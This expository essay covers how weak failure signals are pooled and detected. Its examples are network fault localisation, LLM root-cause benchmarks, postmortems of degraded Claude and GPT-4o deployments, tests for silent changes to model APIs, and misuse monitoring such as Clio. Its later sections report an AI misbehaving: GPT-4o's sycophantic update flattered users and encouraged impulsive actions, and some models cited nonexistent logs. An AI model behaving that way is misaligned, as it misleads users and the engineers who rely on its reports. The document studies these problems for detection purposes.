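Suppose a switch loses 1% of packets at random, and a health check sends it one packet a second and raises an alarm after three losses in a row. The alarm would take about 12 days on average to go off. A web page that needs 100 packets would have a 63% chance of losing at least one, so the page's users would have much better evidence of the fault than the health check provides.

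Panorama, a system for detecting such failures, uses this evidence by collecting the observations of a component's clients, which are the other programs that send it requests. One failed request means little, because the client or the network between them could be at fault. If many clients have trouble with the same component and not with others, the component is the likely cause. (The next section describes how such reports can vote on the location of a fault.)

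Microsoft's Azure cloud provides some evidence that pooling failures this way is useful. Its virtual machines use disks in separate storage clusters, so a disk failure may come from the machine, the storage or the network between them. *Deepview* describes a system that cut the number of unexplained disk failures from tens of thousands to several hundred and the time to detect incidents to under ten minutes. The system also found gray failures in storage.

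Clients can only report on components they use. A backup server that receives no requests may be broken for months before anyone needs it, which is when its failure does the most harm. If all the clients reach a server through the same faulty switch, their reports will all wrongly identify the server as the source of the fault. Clients also have to recognise a failure before they can report it. If a server with a faulty core promptly returns a wrong total, it will pass its own health check and its clients won't detect an error to report.

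## How are many symptoms traced to one cause?

An engineer who knows the route of each request can avoid blaming a server for a faulty switch on the way to it, because requests to other servers through the same switch will also be failing. Other kinds of known structure that help trace symptoms to a cause are lists of each fault's usual effects, maps of which machines belong together, and records of what each machine runs.

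### Voting on a faulty link

*007* (Arzani, Ciraci and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses voting to locate faulty links in Microsoft's data-centre networks. When a connection loses a packet, the sending computer detects the loss and resends the packet. 007 then sends probe packets along the same route to identify its links. Any of these links could have lost the packet, so each of the route's h links gets 1/h of a vote. Every 30 seconds, 007 adds up the votes and ranks the links.

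Suppose a small network has four racks of servers, A to D, and two central switches, 1 and 2. Link A1 joins rack A to switch 1, and the other links are named the same way. Traffic between racks passes through one switch, so each route has two links. A1 is faulty and causes packet losses on three connections, while a fourth connection loses a packet elsewhere by chance.

| Connection that lost packets | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | B2 | C2 |
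|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B through switch 1 | ½ | ½ | | | | |
| A to C through switch 1 | ½ | | ½ | | | |
| D to A through switch 1 | ½ | | | ½ | | |
| B to C through switch 2 | | | | | ½ | ½ |
| **Total** | **1½** | **½** | **½** | **½** | **½** | **½** |

None of the four losses identifies a link by itself, but A1 has three times as many votes as any other link.

To look for more faults, 007 treats the top link as the cause of every loss on the routes through it. It subtracts an estimate of the votes that these losses gave to other links, then repeats until no remaining link has at least 1% of all votes. In the example, B1, C1 and D1 drop to zero, but B2 and C2 keep their half votes, so 007 would also wrongly flag one of them. With thousands of losses, the votes from a single chance loss would fall below the cutoff.

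In simulations with chance losses, 007 did much better than finding the smallest set of links that explains every loss. That method is too slow for a large network, and it has to treat some link as faulty to explain each chance loss, however much traffic there is.

### How well does 007 work?

A link that loses 0.05% of its packets is hard to notice from any one connection, since a connection that sends 100 packets has only a 5% chance of losing one. Arzani and colleagues injected losses at this rate into one link of a test network with 80 links. The faulty link ranked first 89% of the time and always in the top two. At loss rates of 0.1% and 1%, it always ranked first.

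Two faulty links were harder to identify than one. When one lost 0.2% of its packets and the other 0.1%, the worse link always ranked first, but the other ranked second only 47% of the time. Healthy links that share many routes with the worse link can collect more votes than the weaker faulty link. In larger simulations, where one faulty link was far worse than the rest, 007 missed more of the weaker ones as the number of faults grew, because the extra losses raised the total number of votes and the cutoff was 1% of that total. The faulty links were still near the top of the ranking, so an engineer who worked down the list would have found nearly all of them.

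Voting also depends on correct routes. If a stored map wrongly showed rack A's traffic going through switch 2, the votes for A1 would go to A2 and someone might replace a good cable. 007 reduces this risk by tracing each route within milliseconds of a loss. Arzani and colleagues checked it against a tool that captures every packet, using traffic from nine servers over a total of five hours, and the routes and the faulty links matched in every case. Even with correct routes, voting cannot distinguish between two links that always appear on the same routes, because they receive identical votes.

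In production, 007 identified a link for each of 281 previously unexplained virtual machine restarts. System logs showed brief losses between the server and its rack switch in 262 of these cases. This is good supporting evidence, but some of the matches could be coincidences, and checking that would require knowing how often such losses occur on machines that do not restart. 007 also found every problem that Microsoft's earlier tools found during the same deployment.

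### Matching symptoms to fault signatures

007 considers only one type of fault, a link that loses packets. In most systems, different faults cause different combinations of symptoms. The codebook method, which dates from network management in the 1990s, lists the symptoms each fault should cause and looks for the fault whose list best matches the observed symptoms. The table is an invented codebook for an online shop, where 1 means the fault causes the symptom.

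| Fault | Slow pages | Failed logins | Late reports | Failed payments | Missing images | Delayed emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing database disk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty network switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expired security certificate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If every alarm worked, logins and payments alone would distinguish the three faults. But one missed alarm would then make an expired certificate look like a bad disk or a bad switch. With all six symptoms, any two rows differ in four places, and each row differs in three places from a healthy system, which has no symptoms. The closest match is therefore still correct after one missing or false symptom. For example, if an operator sees only slow pages and late reports, the best explanation is a bad disk with one missed alarm.

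Two simultaneous faults can use up this margin. The disk and the switch together cause every symptom except delayed emails. This pattern is equally far from both rows, so the operator can at least tell that no single fault fits. But if the alarm for failed logins is also lost, the closest match is the switch with one false alarm, and nobody looks for the bad disk. An engineer could add a row for every pair of faults, but 100 faults would require 4,950 extra rows.

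An outdated codebook has a similar effect. Suppose the shop has moved its payment system to another switch, so that a fault in the old switch now causes only slow pages and missing images. The method still identifies the fault, because only one symptom differs from the codebook. If the alarm for slow pages also fails, the missing images look like a single false alarm in a healthy system.

Treating symptoms as present or absent also discards the information in readings below the alarm threshold. Adding up the scores of the streams in each signature preserves some of it. If the bad disk shifts each of its three streams by 1.5 standard deviations, and the noise is independent, their total shifts by 3 × 1.5 / √3 = 2.6 of its own standard deviations. Adding up all six streams would give only 1.8. The codebook helps with detection as well as diagnosis because it shows which weak signals to combine.

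### Grouping anomalies by topology

Operators often know which devices belong together even when they cannot list the symptoms of every fault. DeCorus, an anomaly detector that IBM researchers developed for network device log messages, uses this knowledge. It scores the separate streams, then combines the scores at higher levels of the system.

Suppose a network has 400 devices in 20 groups of 20, and each healthy device has a 5% chance of looking anomalous. On average, 20 devices look anomalous, or one per group. A fault in the equipment that serves one group then makes five more of its devices look anomalous. The network's total rises from 20 to 25, an increase of only 1.1 standard deviations. But the affected group now has six anomalous devices, and a healthy group has only a 0.03% chance of having at least six. The operator can then receive one report about the group instead of six alarms,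 which would also help during an alarm flood. FBDetect, which works with code rather than network devices, merges duplicate reports for a similar reason.

If the map wrongly spreads the five affected devices across groups, with at most two in each, those groups will typically have two or three anomalous devices. About 8% of healthy groups have at least three, so the fault doesn't stand out from ordinary variation. Two faults in the same group will look like one larger fault, and an engineer who repairs one of them may be puzzled when the anomalies continue. Grouping by location also works poorly for a software fault that affects a few devices in every group.

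### Searching for shared attributes

MacroBase, a data analysis system, can help with such a fault because it does not need a map. It marks unusual readings and then searches for attributes, such as a software version or a phone model, that are much more common among those readings than among the rest. One measure of this difference is the risk ratio, which is the anomaly rate among readings with the attribute divided by the rate among readings without it.

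Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 phones report anomalous battery use. Version 7.2 of an app is on 1,000 of the phones, and 200 of those are anomalous. That is 20%, compared with 0.81% of the other phones, so the risk ratio is about 25. If the most popular brand accounts for 700 of the 1,000 anomalies and 70,000 of the phones, its risk ratio is 1.

A search like this can detect a shift too small to see on any one phone. With the earlier half-deviation shift, 0.62% of faulty readings exceeded a threshold of 3, compared with 0.13% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 phones with the bad version, that is about six anomalies, compared with about one among 1,000 healthy phones. With a threshold of 1, the counts would be about 309 and 159. The risk ratio falls from 4.6 to 1.9, but the evidence is much stronger because the excess is 13 standard deviations instead of 4. A search that ranks attributes only by risk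 ratio would therefore score the bad version higher at the threshold where the evidence is weaker. It could also give a very high rank to an attribute that occurs on one anomalous phone, so MacroBase also requires an attribute to cover a minimum share of the anomalies.

Another fault can hide the pattern. If a network outage also makes 5,000 phones without version 7.2 anomalous, the risk ratio for version 7.2 drops from 25 to 3.4. Attributes can also overlap. If only Canadian phones have the new version, "Canada" will score as highly as the version. No search can find a difference that the records omit. General Motors changed its ignition switch without changing the part number, so a search of accident data by part number would have grouped the old and new switches.

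### Can language models diagnose faults from telemetry?

These methods depend on a structure that someone recorded beforehand. A language model already contains a good deal of information about how software fails, so it might be able to infer the cause from raw telemetry without a prepared codebook.

OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well models trace symptoms to their cause. It contains 335 failures and 68 gigabytes of data, including metrics (regular measurements such as CPU use), logs (messages that programs write) and traces (records of a request's path through the system). For each case, a model gets a 30-minute period in which something failed. Depending on the question, it has to name the faulty component, the type of fault, the time the fault began, or some combination. The time must be correct to within a minute, and a case counts as solved only if every requested item is correct.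 *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model at first solved about 11% of the cases, even with an agent designed for the task.

That agent has one part that plans the investigation and another that writes and runs Python code (*EviRCA*, 2026). *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that the agent often failed to examine all the files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. Half an hour of telemetry is about 2 gigabytes, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent has to choose what to look at.

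The strongest published results Gopal and Krishnan had found by July 2026 came from RCAFlow, which turns troubleshooting documents into step-by-step workflows. It used the model DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the share of cases solved in each of the benchmark's three datasets, with and without written rules about the system's faults.

| Dataset | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 40% | 13% |
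| Market | 34% | 10% |
| Telecom | 47% | 16% |

This is a large improvement on 11%, but most of the gain disappears without the rules, which serve much the same purpose as a codebook. *DataTrace* (November 2026) still describes strong models as solving well under half of OpenRCA's cases. These figures may understate what the newest models can do, because RCAFlow and Gopal and Krishnan's main experiments used older ones (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.2).

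### Do models lack knowledge or a method?

Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate the value of such rules from that of a good procedure. A program extracted the anomalies from each period, so GPT-5.2 had the same evidence in every version of the experiment. They then gave a model the correct answers to earlier cases and asked it to explain which evidence supported each one. The model used these explanations to write rules for telling similar faults apart. They tested the rules on 78 cases from a separate deployment of the same system.

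With a fixed five-step procedure, GPT-5.2 solved 14% of the cases when it had no fault rules, 19% with rules it had written from only the fault names and the list of measurements, 24% with rules developed by hand with an AI assistant, and 36% with the rules from the worked explanations. This is good evidence that knowledge of a particular system helps. But the two deployments had the same layout and the same types of fault, so the rules might not help much in an unfamiliar system.

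The procedure may have been harmful. With both the procedure and the fault rules removed, the number of solved cases rose from 11 to 22, although this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One of the procedure's rules favoured the anomaly that began first, since causes come before effects. But some of the thresholds were at the 95th percentile of a day's readings, so they flagged about 5% of those readings whether or not anything was wrong. With one reading a minute, a healthy stream would have 1.5 anomalies in the average half hour, and across many streams the earliest anomaly would usually be noise. The rule can also hide the later of two independent faults. Removing only this rule increased the number of solved cases by eight.

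Learning the structure from the data did not work well either. Gopal and Krishnan tried four standard methods that infer which measurements influence which. Even when given the set of measurements to use, all four did worse than listing the three components with the largest anomalies. That list contained the faulty component 64% of the time when the set was given and 14% of the time, close to chance, when it was not. Half an hour at one reading a minute gives only about 30 readings per stream, too few to learn the dependencies among many streams.

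### What a correct answer leaves out

A model can name the right component through faulty reasoning, which gives an engineer little reason to trust its next answer. OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to the OpenRCA benchmark, therefore also records how each fault spread through the system. According to *DataTrace*, a large share of correct answers on OpenRCA 2.0 were not grounded in the evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) also grades the investigation as well as the final answer. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of open-source models, lists citing alerts or logs that do not exist among the models' reasoning failures.

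OpenRCA's task is also easier than monitoring because the model is given the time period to examine, and every period contains a failure. In Gopal and Krishnan's experiments, the model was also given the number of causes, one or two. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model would detect a weak fault unprompted or raise a false alarm during a half hour with no failure.

### One model instance for each component

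Some companies already use language models for this kind of continuous monitoring. The engineering post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Scion, a system that stores the company's code and its history. Anthropic built it because the number of code changes merged each day had risen from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Anthropic says it assigned separate instances of its Claude model, which it calls "superfans", to watch individual components, such as Scion's cache. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes this explanation at length. Each superfan can read its component's telemetry and logs, and Anthropic compares it to an engineer with "nothing better to do than to refresh charts".

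Anthropic kept its ordinary alerts but says the superfans can detect subtle and novel problems and make those alerts seem one-dimensional by comparison. This is a developer's report about its own product, without a controlled comparison. The passage includes no counts of the faults the superfans found, the faults they missed, or their false reports. A useful test would record every superfan report and ordinary alert over several months, then have engineers judge them without knowing which system produced each one.

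Congdon, a software engineer, is also enthusiastic. He built a prototype in which a model reads a service's code and writes a monitoring plan, an ordinary program carries out the plan, and a model investigates anything the program flags. He found this gave cleaner signals at a much lower cost than leaving everything to the model, but he reports no measurements. *EviRCA* divides the work similarly, with a fixed program extracting the evidence and a language model reasoning about it.

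Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, is more cautious in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* He considers Claude excellent at reading logs and traces but says it still struggles to distinguish causes from correlations. The two views are compatible if models are better at detection than at diagnosis. Assigning one instance to each component may also make diagnosis harder when a fault affects several components slightly. Each instance would see only one weak signal, as GM's engineers did with the stalls and the airbags, and a person or another program would have to combine the instances' reports.

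## How are small declines in a deployed AI model noticed?

Like a server with a faulty core, a language model can pass its health checks while giving more bad answers than before. Answer quality is harder to measure than CPU use because a person or a program has to judge each answer, and even a healthy model gets some wrong. A small decline therefore looks like a slight increase in the problems users already complain about.

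### Three bugs at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a month in which some users of its Claude models got worse answers. On 5 August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more of them to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, and by then there were two more bugs.

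| Bug | Models | Typical symptom | Began | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | 5 August | 4 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | 25–26 August | 4 September |

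The symptoms also depended on where people used Claude. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs did not affect either service. Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that had reached a wrong server usually stayed there. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message during this period. Some had long runs of them, so two programmers using the tool on the same day could see different quality.

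Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks and spot checks had not shown a decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the jump with a routine change made to the routing that day. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not reported.

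The compiler bug was particularly hard to find. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. A workaround written in December 2024 for a related problem had masked the bug until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause.

As in the codebook example, simultaneous faults produced a mixture of symptoms that matched no single fault. Anthropic's status-page incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later described three. All these figures come from Anthropic, and they do not measure how much worse the affected answers were.

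### How many answers would a test need?

Suppose that a healthy model succeeds at 80% of requests and that the wrong servers lower this to 50%. (Both numbers are invented.) If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, overall success falls by 0.8% of 30 points, or 0.24 points. With n graded requests, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/n). For the drop to equal 5 standard errors, which an alarm set at 3 would very probably detect, the test needs

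n = 25 × 0.16 / 0.0024² ≈ 690,000

A test of only the requests that reached the wrong servers has to detect the full drop of 30 points:

n = 25 × 0.16 / 0.3² ≈ 45

The second test needs about 15,600 times fewer requests, because diluting a fault by a factor of 125 multiplies the required sample size by 125². FBDetect needs fewer samples for the same reason when it measures subroutines instead of whole servers.

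The next table assumes that a company sends 1,000 test questions an hour to its working servers, spread in proportion to ordinary traffic.

| Test | Drop in success | Graded answers needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All servers, 0.8% of requests affected | 0.24 points | 690,000 | 29 days |
| All servers, 16% affected | 4.8 points | 1,700 | under 2 hours |
| Affected servers only, 0.8% of requests | 30 points | 45 | under 6 hours |

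The real fault stayed at about 0.8% for 24 days, so the overall test in this example would still have been collecting answers when the routing change made the problem much worse. The only difference between the first and third tests is that, in the third, somebody recorded which server answered each question.

Grading real requests instead of fixed test questions also adds an error that collecting more requests won't remove, because the mix of requests changes. If 1% of traffic moves from an easy task with 90% success to a hard one with 60%, overall success falls by 0.3 points, which is more than the fault lowers it.

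The company also does not know in advance which servers to examine. If it grades 45 answers from each of 1,000 groups of servers and sets the alarm at 3 standard errors, it can expect one or two false alarms per round. If it grades 87 answers per group and sets the alarm at 5 standard errors, a false alarm is unlikely, and it will still detect the fault about 93% of the time. This takes 87,000 answers, an eighth of what the overall test needs.

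Breaking down the data reveals a decline only if the records contain the right label. Sorting by model version would not have separated the misrouted requests, because they were all for Sonnet 4. The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes (how many requests a server processes together) and model configurations, so engineers would have needed to record both.

### Canary releases

A canary release gives a new version to a small group of users before everyone else. The company can then compare the two groups over the same hours, so a change in the mix of requests affects both. Anthropic used canary groups in 2025, but they did not reveal the bugs. A canary reduces dilution only for faults that affect most requests in the new version. If a fault affects 0.8% of the requests in the canary group, it is as diluted as before, and the company has fewer requests in which to detect it.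 A canary can also miss a fault if engineers don't check the quality of answers. They would have had little reason to check more than server load when testing the routing change of 29 August, because it was not an update to the model.

After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and had developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. Under the formula above, both changes make a decline easier to detect. If the broken servers failed every test question instead of half, the drop within the affected group would be 80 points, and a handful of answers would be enough to detect it.

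### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic published a second postmortem, this time about its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes about a month of complaints to three changes in the tool, none of which affected developers who used the models directly:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the tool appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
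- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users on different dates, and the total again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

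Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. It considered that trade acceptable, but many users did not, and a statistical test could not have settled the disagreement.

The bug with idle sessions had two symptoms that users reported separately. Claude forgot why it had done things, and some users ran out of their usage allowance sooner than expected. Anthropic believes both came from the deleted reasoning, because the deletions also prevented its servers from reusing stored work. Connecting the two complaints would have provided a useful clue, since a drop in the model's capability alone would not explain why allowances ran out early.

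Anthropic's staff were poorly placed to notice the bug. An unrelated experiment on internal servers made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The bug also got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and staff use of the tool. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have.

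The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the problem later by removing one line of the instructions at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, and each version was tested on a separate set of 500 tasks, the difference would have a standard error of 2.6 points, almost as large as the drop itself. Each version would need about 3,400 tasks for the drop to equal 3 standard errors. Fewer would be needed if both versions were given the same tasks and mostly failed on the same ones.

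The postmortem does not include the number or size of the evaluations, so it is hard to tell whether the 3% drop was due to chance. Removing one instruction has little downside, though, so acting on weak evidence was reasonable.

Fortune (2026) quoted a user who doubted that Anthropic had resolved every issue and had found Claude Code barely usable for the past couple of days. The trouble might have been an early symptom of a fourth fault or part of the usual background of complaints, and a single report isn't enough to tell which.

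### A decline that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Dilution was not the problem, because the update went to everyone. Sample size was hardly an obstacle either, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

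According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in pre-release offline evaluations and in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a bigger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

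The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings to check the result, so it was least able to detect the fault this training was likely to cause. OpenAI thinks several changes contributed to the fault, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off". They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users in the test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

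The testers' unease resembles the experienced nurse's first glance at the baby, and the false alarm rate is unknown for both. OpenAI does not say how many earlier updates had felt slightly off but turned out to be fine. It has still committed to blocking launches on the basis of such judgements, even when the A/B results look good. That is probably sensible if a false alarm usually delays a launch by a few days.

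OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Anthropic took weeks to reach the same point in 2025. OpenAI was surely faster partly because the fault in its update reached every user at once and was visible in ordinary conversation.

### What user reports can show

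An example with invented numbers shows why complaints about Claude could look normal for most of August. Suppose a company receives an average of 1,000 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 100, and people complain five times as often about affected requests as about others. If 0.8% of requests are affected, complaints rise to 1,032 a day, an increase of about a third of a standard deviation. Over 24 days, the total would rise by only 1.6 times its own standard deviation. If 16% are affected, complaints rise to 1,640 a day, and the increase is obvious within a day.

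The contents of a report can be much more informative than the number of reports. A healthy model almost never puts a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer, so a single example is strong evidence of a fault. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. In both postmortems, it credits users' specific examples with helping it find the problems. Its engineers also have more freedom to read conversations that users have reported.

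### Testing whether a model has changed

Customers can't see which server answered a request, but they can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. They have reason to do this even when nothing seems wrong, because some companies that sell access to a model may quantize it (round its internal numbers to save memory) without telling anyone.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with those from a reference copy of the model. They collect an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, using 20 to 25 prompts. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, their program counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of one). If answers from the same source match each other more than they match answers from the other source, the two models probably differ. The program can estimate how large a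 difference chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and repeating the calculation each time.

With a false alarm rate of 5%, this method had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It did much worse on models with the mildest rounding, from 32 bits to 16. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

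*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. At one, the answers from "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" differed from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove a service honest, because the result covers only the prompts tested.

A model can also change without getting worse. In one of Gao and colleagues' comparisons, on programming tasks, the size of the difference between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. A test for change is most useful when the model should have stayed the same. At OpenAI, such a test would have raised an alarm for every update, good or bad, because each was supposed to change the model.

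### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some services return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and compares the log-probabilities for the first token of the answer. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests before comparing.

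Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by only one step of extra training. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

Gao and colleagues' test does worse here than in their own paper, probably because many of these alterations are much smaller. The main drawback of log-probabilities is that only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them.

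Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. The number of real changes among the 37 is therefore unknown.

A follow-up, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the answers themselves. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. A model gives each possible token a score, and the odds between two tokens are

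exp(difference in scores / temperature)

where temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a small change to the model raises one of them by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, which would take thousands of answers to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to more than 99.99%, and a few answers are enough. If one token had been far ahead from the start, the same change would have had no visible effect.

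With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to low temperature, reached 0.61 at the same cost. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the method found eight lasting changes. One of these coincided with a company's public notice that it had replaced the model. The search for suitable prompts failed for about a fifth of the services the researchers tried.

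### Accumulating evidence and allowing small changes

Accumulating evidence over repeated checks can also reveal small changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests per check, compares the answers with a baseline and combines the evidence across checks using a version of the betting tests described earlier. In a trial with hourly checks, it detected four of five kinds of change at the next check, including quantization and a switch to another model. The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect.

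The results were harder to interpret on commercial services. In November 2025, nearly every check of one company's copy of the model Kimi K2 raised an alarm, while checks of the developer's own copy raised none. An operator would learn little from repeated alarms about a service that is always unstable. Leshin and colleagues also compare each company with all the others serving the same model, to find which one is unusual without needing an older baseline.

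Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that can ignore changes smaller than a set tolerance. It gives two versions of a model the same prompts, and a program scores each answer for one behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how to bet on the difference between the versions. After each prompt, the test divides the winnings by a fixed factor that depends on the tolerance, so betting on a difference smaller than the tolerance should not make money in the long run.

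In one experiment, extra training had removed some of the models' safeguards. With no tolerance, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered models within 2,000 samples, and false alarms stayed below 5%. In another experiment, with a tolerance, it distinguished two models of clearly different translation ability in nearly all runs after 100 samples. The test can detect only changes in what the scoring program measures, so a toxicity score would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery. Richter and colleagues say the test is also not designed for very isolated changes, such as a hidden response to one particular phrase.

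In the controlled experiments with all these tests, every request went to the altered model. Anthropic's routing bug would have been much harder to detect from outside. With 0.8% of requests affected, a check of 15 answers has only an 11% chance of including even one from the wrong servers, and a check of 250 would include two on average. Anthropic could avoid this by testing each group of servers separately and comparing it with the others. But it runs Claude on three kinds of chip, which may give slightly different answers even when all of them are working correctly. A test that can detect a single step of training might flag those differences too, so Anthropic would need a tolerance like Richter and colleagues', set from measurements of servers known to work.

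## How are signs of AI misuse combined across conversations and accounts?

An AI model that works as intended can still help someone commit fraud. To detect this, the company that runs the model has to monitor users' requests, but a single request often reveals little. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, but thousands of clicks on advertisements would be hard to explain as testing. More generally, a harmful task can be spread over many requests that each look innocuous.

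OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts requests such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website in a "gray zone", because they could be part of ordinary work or a fraud. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging such requests one at a time.

### Counting flags on one account

Suppose a classifier, a program that labels conversations as suspicious or harmless, flags 1% of conversations from ordinary accounts and 10% from accounts that are misusing the model. The numbers in this example are invented. One flagged conversation multiplies the odds that an account is misusing the model by 10. If one account in 1,000 is doing so, the flag raises the chance of misuse from 0.1% to only about 1%.

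Several flags are much stronger evidence if they are independent. An ordinary account then has a 0.10% chance of getting three or more flags in 20 conversations, while a misusing account has a 32% chance. Three or more flags therefore multiply the odds of misuse by about 320 and raise its probability to 24%.

But flags on the same account are rarely independent, because people tend to return to the same subjects. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A careers adviser, a network engineer or a keen player could easily collect three flags in 20 conversations without doing anything wrong.

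Suppose that 2% of ordinary users have a speciality like this, which triggers the classifier in 10% of their conversations, and that the average trigger rate for all ordinary users is still 1%.

| Rule for an alarm | Misusing accounts detected | Ordinary accounts flagged, independent flags | Ordinary accounts flagged, 2% specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more flags in 20 conversations | 32% | 0.10% | 0.70% |
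| 6 or more flags in 100 conversations | 94% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

With the specialists included, three flags in 20 conversations multiply the odds of misuse by only 46. Waiting for 100 conversations barely helps, because one ordinary account in 50 produces flags exactly as a misusing account does, so counting flags can never multiply the odds by more than 50. Adding sensors that share noise has a similar limit.

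To do better, the monitor needs information about what the flagged conversations have in common. For example, a network engineer's flagged conversations might all concern one employer's servers. Anthropic has described two systems that use language models to provide this kind of information.

### Clio: grouping similar conversations

Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, looks for patterns across many users. It works in four steps:

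1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted. Clio also records simple facts such as the language and the number of turns.
2. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description.
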